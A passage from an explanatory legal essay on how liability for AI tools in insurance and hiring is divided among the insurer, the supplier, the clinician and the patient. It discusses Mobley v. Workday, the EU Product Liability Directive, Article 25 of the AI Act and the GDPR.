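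The reply holds only if the insurer keeps the promises and the records show it. A log with a name and a time proves that she signed, but it should also show how many files she had that day, how long the system gave her and whether the links worked. Even then she will miss some errors, as experienced readers did in the mammogram experiment when they followed wrong suggestions. The seeded cases show how common such misses are. If seven out of ten clinicians miss a planted error involving an unread scan, a clinician who missed a real error of that kind was behaving like her colleagues, and the fault lies mainly in the tool or the process.

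The insurer can protect both itself and the clinician by stating in the contract that human review does not reduce the supplier's liability for a wrong recommendation, unless the insurer failed to provide the agreed review. Without that sentence, a supplier could treat the clinician's signature as a full defence.

### What a contract cannot move

An indemnity determines who finally pays, but the patient can still claim from whoever is legally liable, and the regulator can still act against whoever owes the duty. If the supplier goes bankrupt, the insurer pays and recovers nothing from the supplier.

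Some clauses are also unenforceable between the parties themselves. Section 1668 of California's Civil Code invalidates contracts that exempt people from responsibility for their own fraud, wilful injury or violation of law. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the state's Supreme Court held that this also bars caps on damages for wilful injury, though parties may still cap damages for an ordinary breach of contract. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton Associates* (2010), a federal appeals court refused to let an apartment company pass the cost of its disability-law violations to the architect of its inaccessible buildings. The court feared that a company able to shift the whole cost would have less reason to obey the law. A court could raise the same objection if an employer relied on its software supplier to pay for discrimination claims.

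### Mobley v. Workday

The supplier can also be directly liable to the affected person. The leading American case concerns Workday, whose software many large employers use to process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says employers using it rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He received one rejection within an hour of applying at 12:55 a.m.

Mobley sued Workday in February 2023. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint but let him amend it. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), she rejected his theory that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not adequately alleged that it finds workers for employers. But she accepted that Workday might be the employers' agent. Federal discrimination laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of one, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated to its software the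 traditional task of rejecting applicants or moving them forward.

Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a supplier secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers using it don't know, so they have not discriminated intentionally. If the supplier isn't covered either, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination. She distinguished software that participates in the decision from software "implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth".

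In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim against Workday as a group, and more than 15,000 have joined. She ruled in March 2026 that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants, as HR Dive reported. In June she let most of the newer claims under California and disability law proceed (CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools*). Workday then failed to get permission to appeal the age ruling immediately.

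Judge Lin has not yet decided whether the other claims can proceed as a class action, although some June headlines implied that she had approved one. Workday opposed a class action on 10 November 2026 and also asked her to break up the age group. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It says that each customer configures the features, that recruiters decide, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000. It adds that applicants report the same rejections or silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. If that comparison held up, it would weaken the plaintiffs' case on causation, but it rests on applicants' own accounts, not a statistical test. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks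 up the age group, its members could still sue individually, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026).

The 2024 ruling decided only that the allegations against Workday, if true, could make it liable. No court has found that Workday discriminated or was anybody's agent. The ruling also concerned employment law, so it applies more naturally to the insurer's recruitment software than to its prior-authorisation tool.

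The ruling still affects drafting, because a clause stating that the supplier "is not the customer's agent" will give the supplier little protection if the software rejects people. A contract schedule that allows only a person to reject applicants would protect it better, as would logs showing which applicants the tool scored. Such logs could have settled much of the present dispute.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

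Suppliers face a different route to direct liability under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including software used over the internet, as a product, and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. Liability is strict, so the injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness.

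According to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), courts may order the defendant to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if it doesn't. A manufacturer also can't avoid liability by arguing that a defect arose after the sale if its own update caused the defect. Article 15 prevents it from excluding or limiting its liability to the injured person by contract. Under Article 13, a third party's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the injured person, so a supplier could not reduce a patient's compensation by arguing that a clinician should have caught the error. The supplier could still try to recover some of the money from the clinician's employer under national law.

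The Directive covers fewer people than this suggests. It compensates individuals for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and loss of non-professional data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses that it doesn't cover purely financial loss. A European patient who paid €900 for a scan after being wrongly refused coverage would recover nothing under it, and neither would a rejected job applicant. A patient whose tumour grew while a wrong refusal delayed her care would have a better claim, but she would have to show that software recommending whether to pay for care was unsafe, not merely inaccurate. The claim would be easier against the maker of a diagnostic tool.

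EU countries also have to put the Directive into effect through national law. In October, Germany was well ahead of Spain, according to The Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Ireland had still not published a draft on 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A person generally can't sue a private company on the basis of a directive alone, so claimants in countries that are late may have to wait. The old rules still govern products already on the market, so the contract should record when the customer's version went on sale.

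### When the customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a customer becomes the provider, and takes on the supplier's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. These duties include risk management, technical documentation and a conformity assessment before use.

A European insurer could become the provider of a high-risk system by accident. Its prior-authorisation tool is not clearly high-risk, but pricing health insurance is, so the insurer might take on the provider's role if an analyst fed the tool's medical summaries and scores into software that sets premiums. The same could happen if a manager used a general chatbot to rank job applicants.

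The original provider must then cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Many suppliers will include such a sentence, which would leave the customer to produce the documentation without their help. The contract can allocate duties when the customer only adds its name to the system, but it can't cancel the effect of giving the system a new purpose. The insurer's rule that unlisted steps are "No AI" therefore protects the insurer as well as its patients. These duties take effect at the same time as the Act's other high-risk rules.

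### What the patient can do herself

The patient has not signed the contract for the tool. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused to let an employee sue her employer's payroll company under the contract between the two companies. An outsider must show, among other things, that benefiting her was a motivating purpose of the contract and that letting her sue fits the parties' reasonable expectations. A patient seeking prior authorisation probably could not sue under the contract either, unless it said otherwise. In the UK, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets outsiders enforce some terms made for their benefit, but commercial contracts routinely exclude it.

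The patient can appeal, ask for an outside review and sue the insurer, but what she can recover depends on her cover. If she is covered through a private employer, federal law usually lets her claim the treatment or its cost, but not damages for harm from the delay. A Californian who bought her own cover may be able to claim for substantial harm under section 3428 of the state's Civil Code if the insurer failed to take ordinary care.

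In the EU, Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation for damage caused by unlawful data processing, including unlawful automated decisions. Any company responsible for the damage can owe the injured person the full amount and must then recover the other companies' shares itself. The EU has withdrawn a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers are divided over reviving the idea. Italy has acted on its own, and Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* describes a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that gives people harmed by AI access to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim against the company's liability insurer.

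The Californian insurer could let its patients enforce one or two terms of the supplier contract, such as the one requiring a fresh decision by a clinician. The supplier will probably object that it can't price claims from thousands of strangers. The insurer can avoid this objection by putting the promise in the patient's own policy: "A licensed clinician will read your records before we refuse or reduce your treatment." The patient is a party to the policy, so she needs no rights under the supplier contract.
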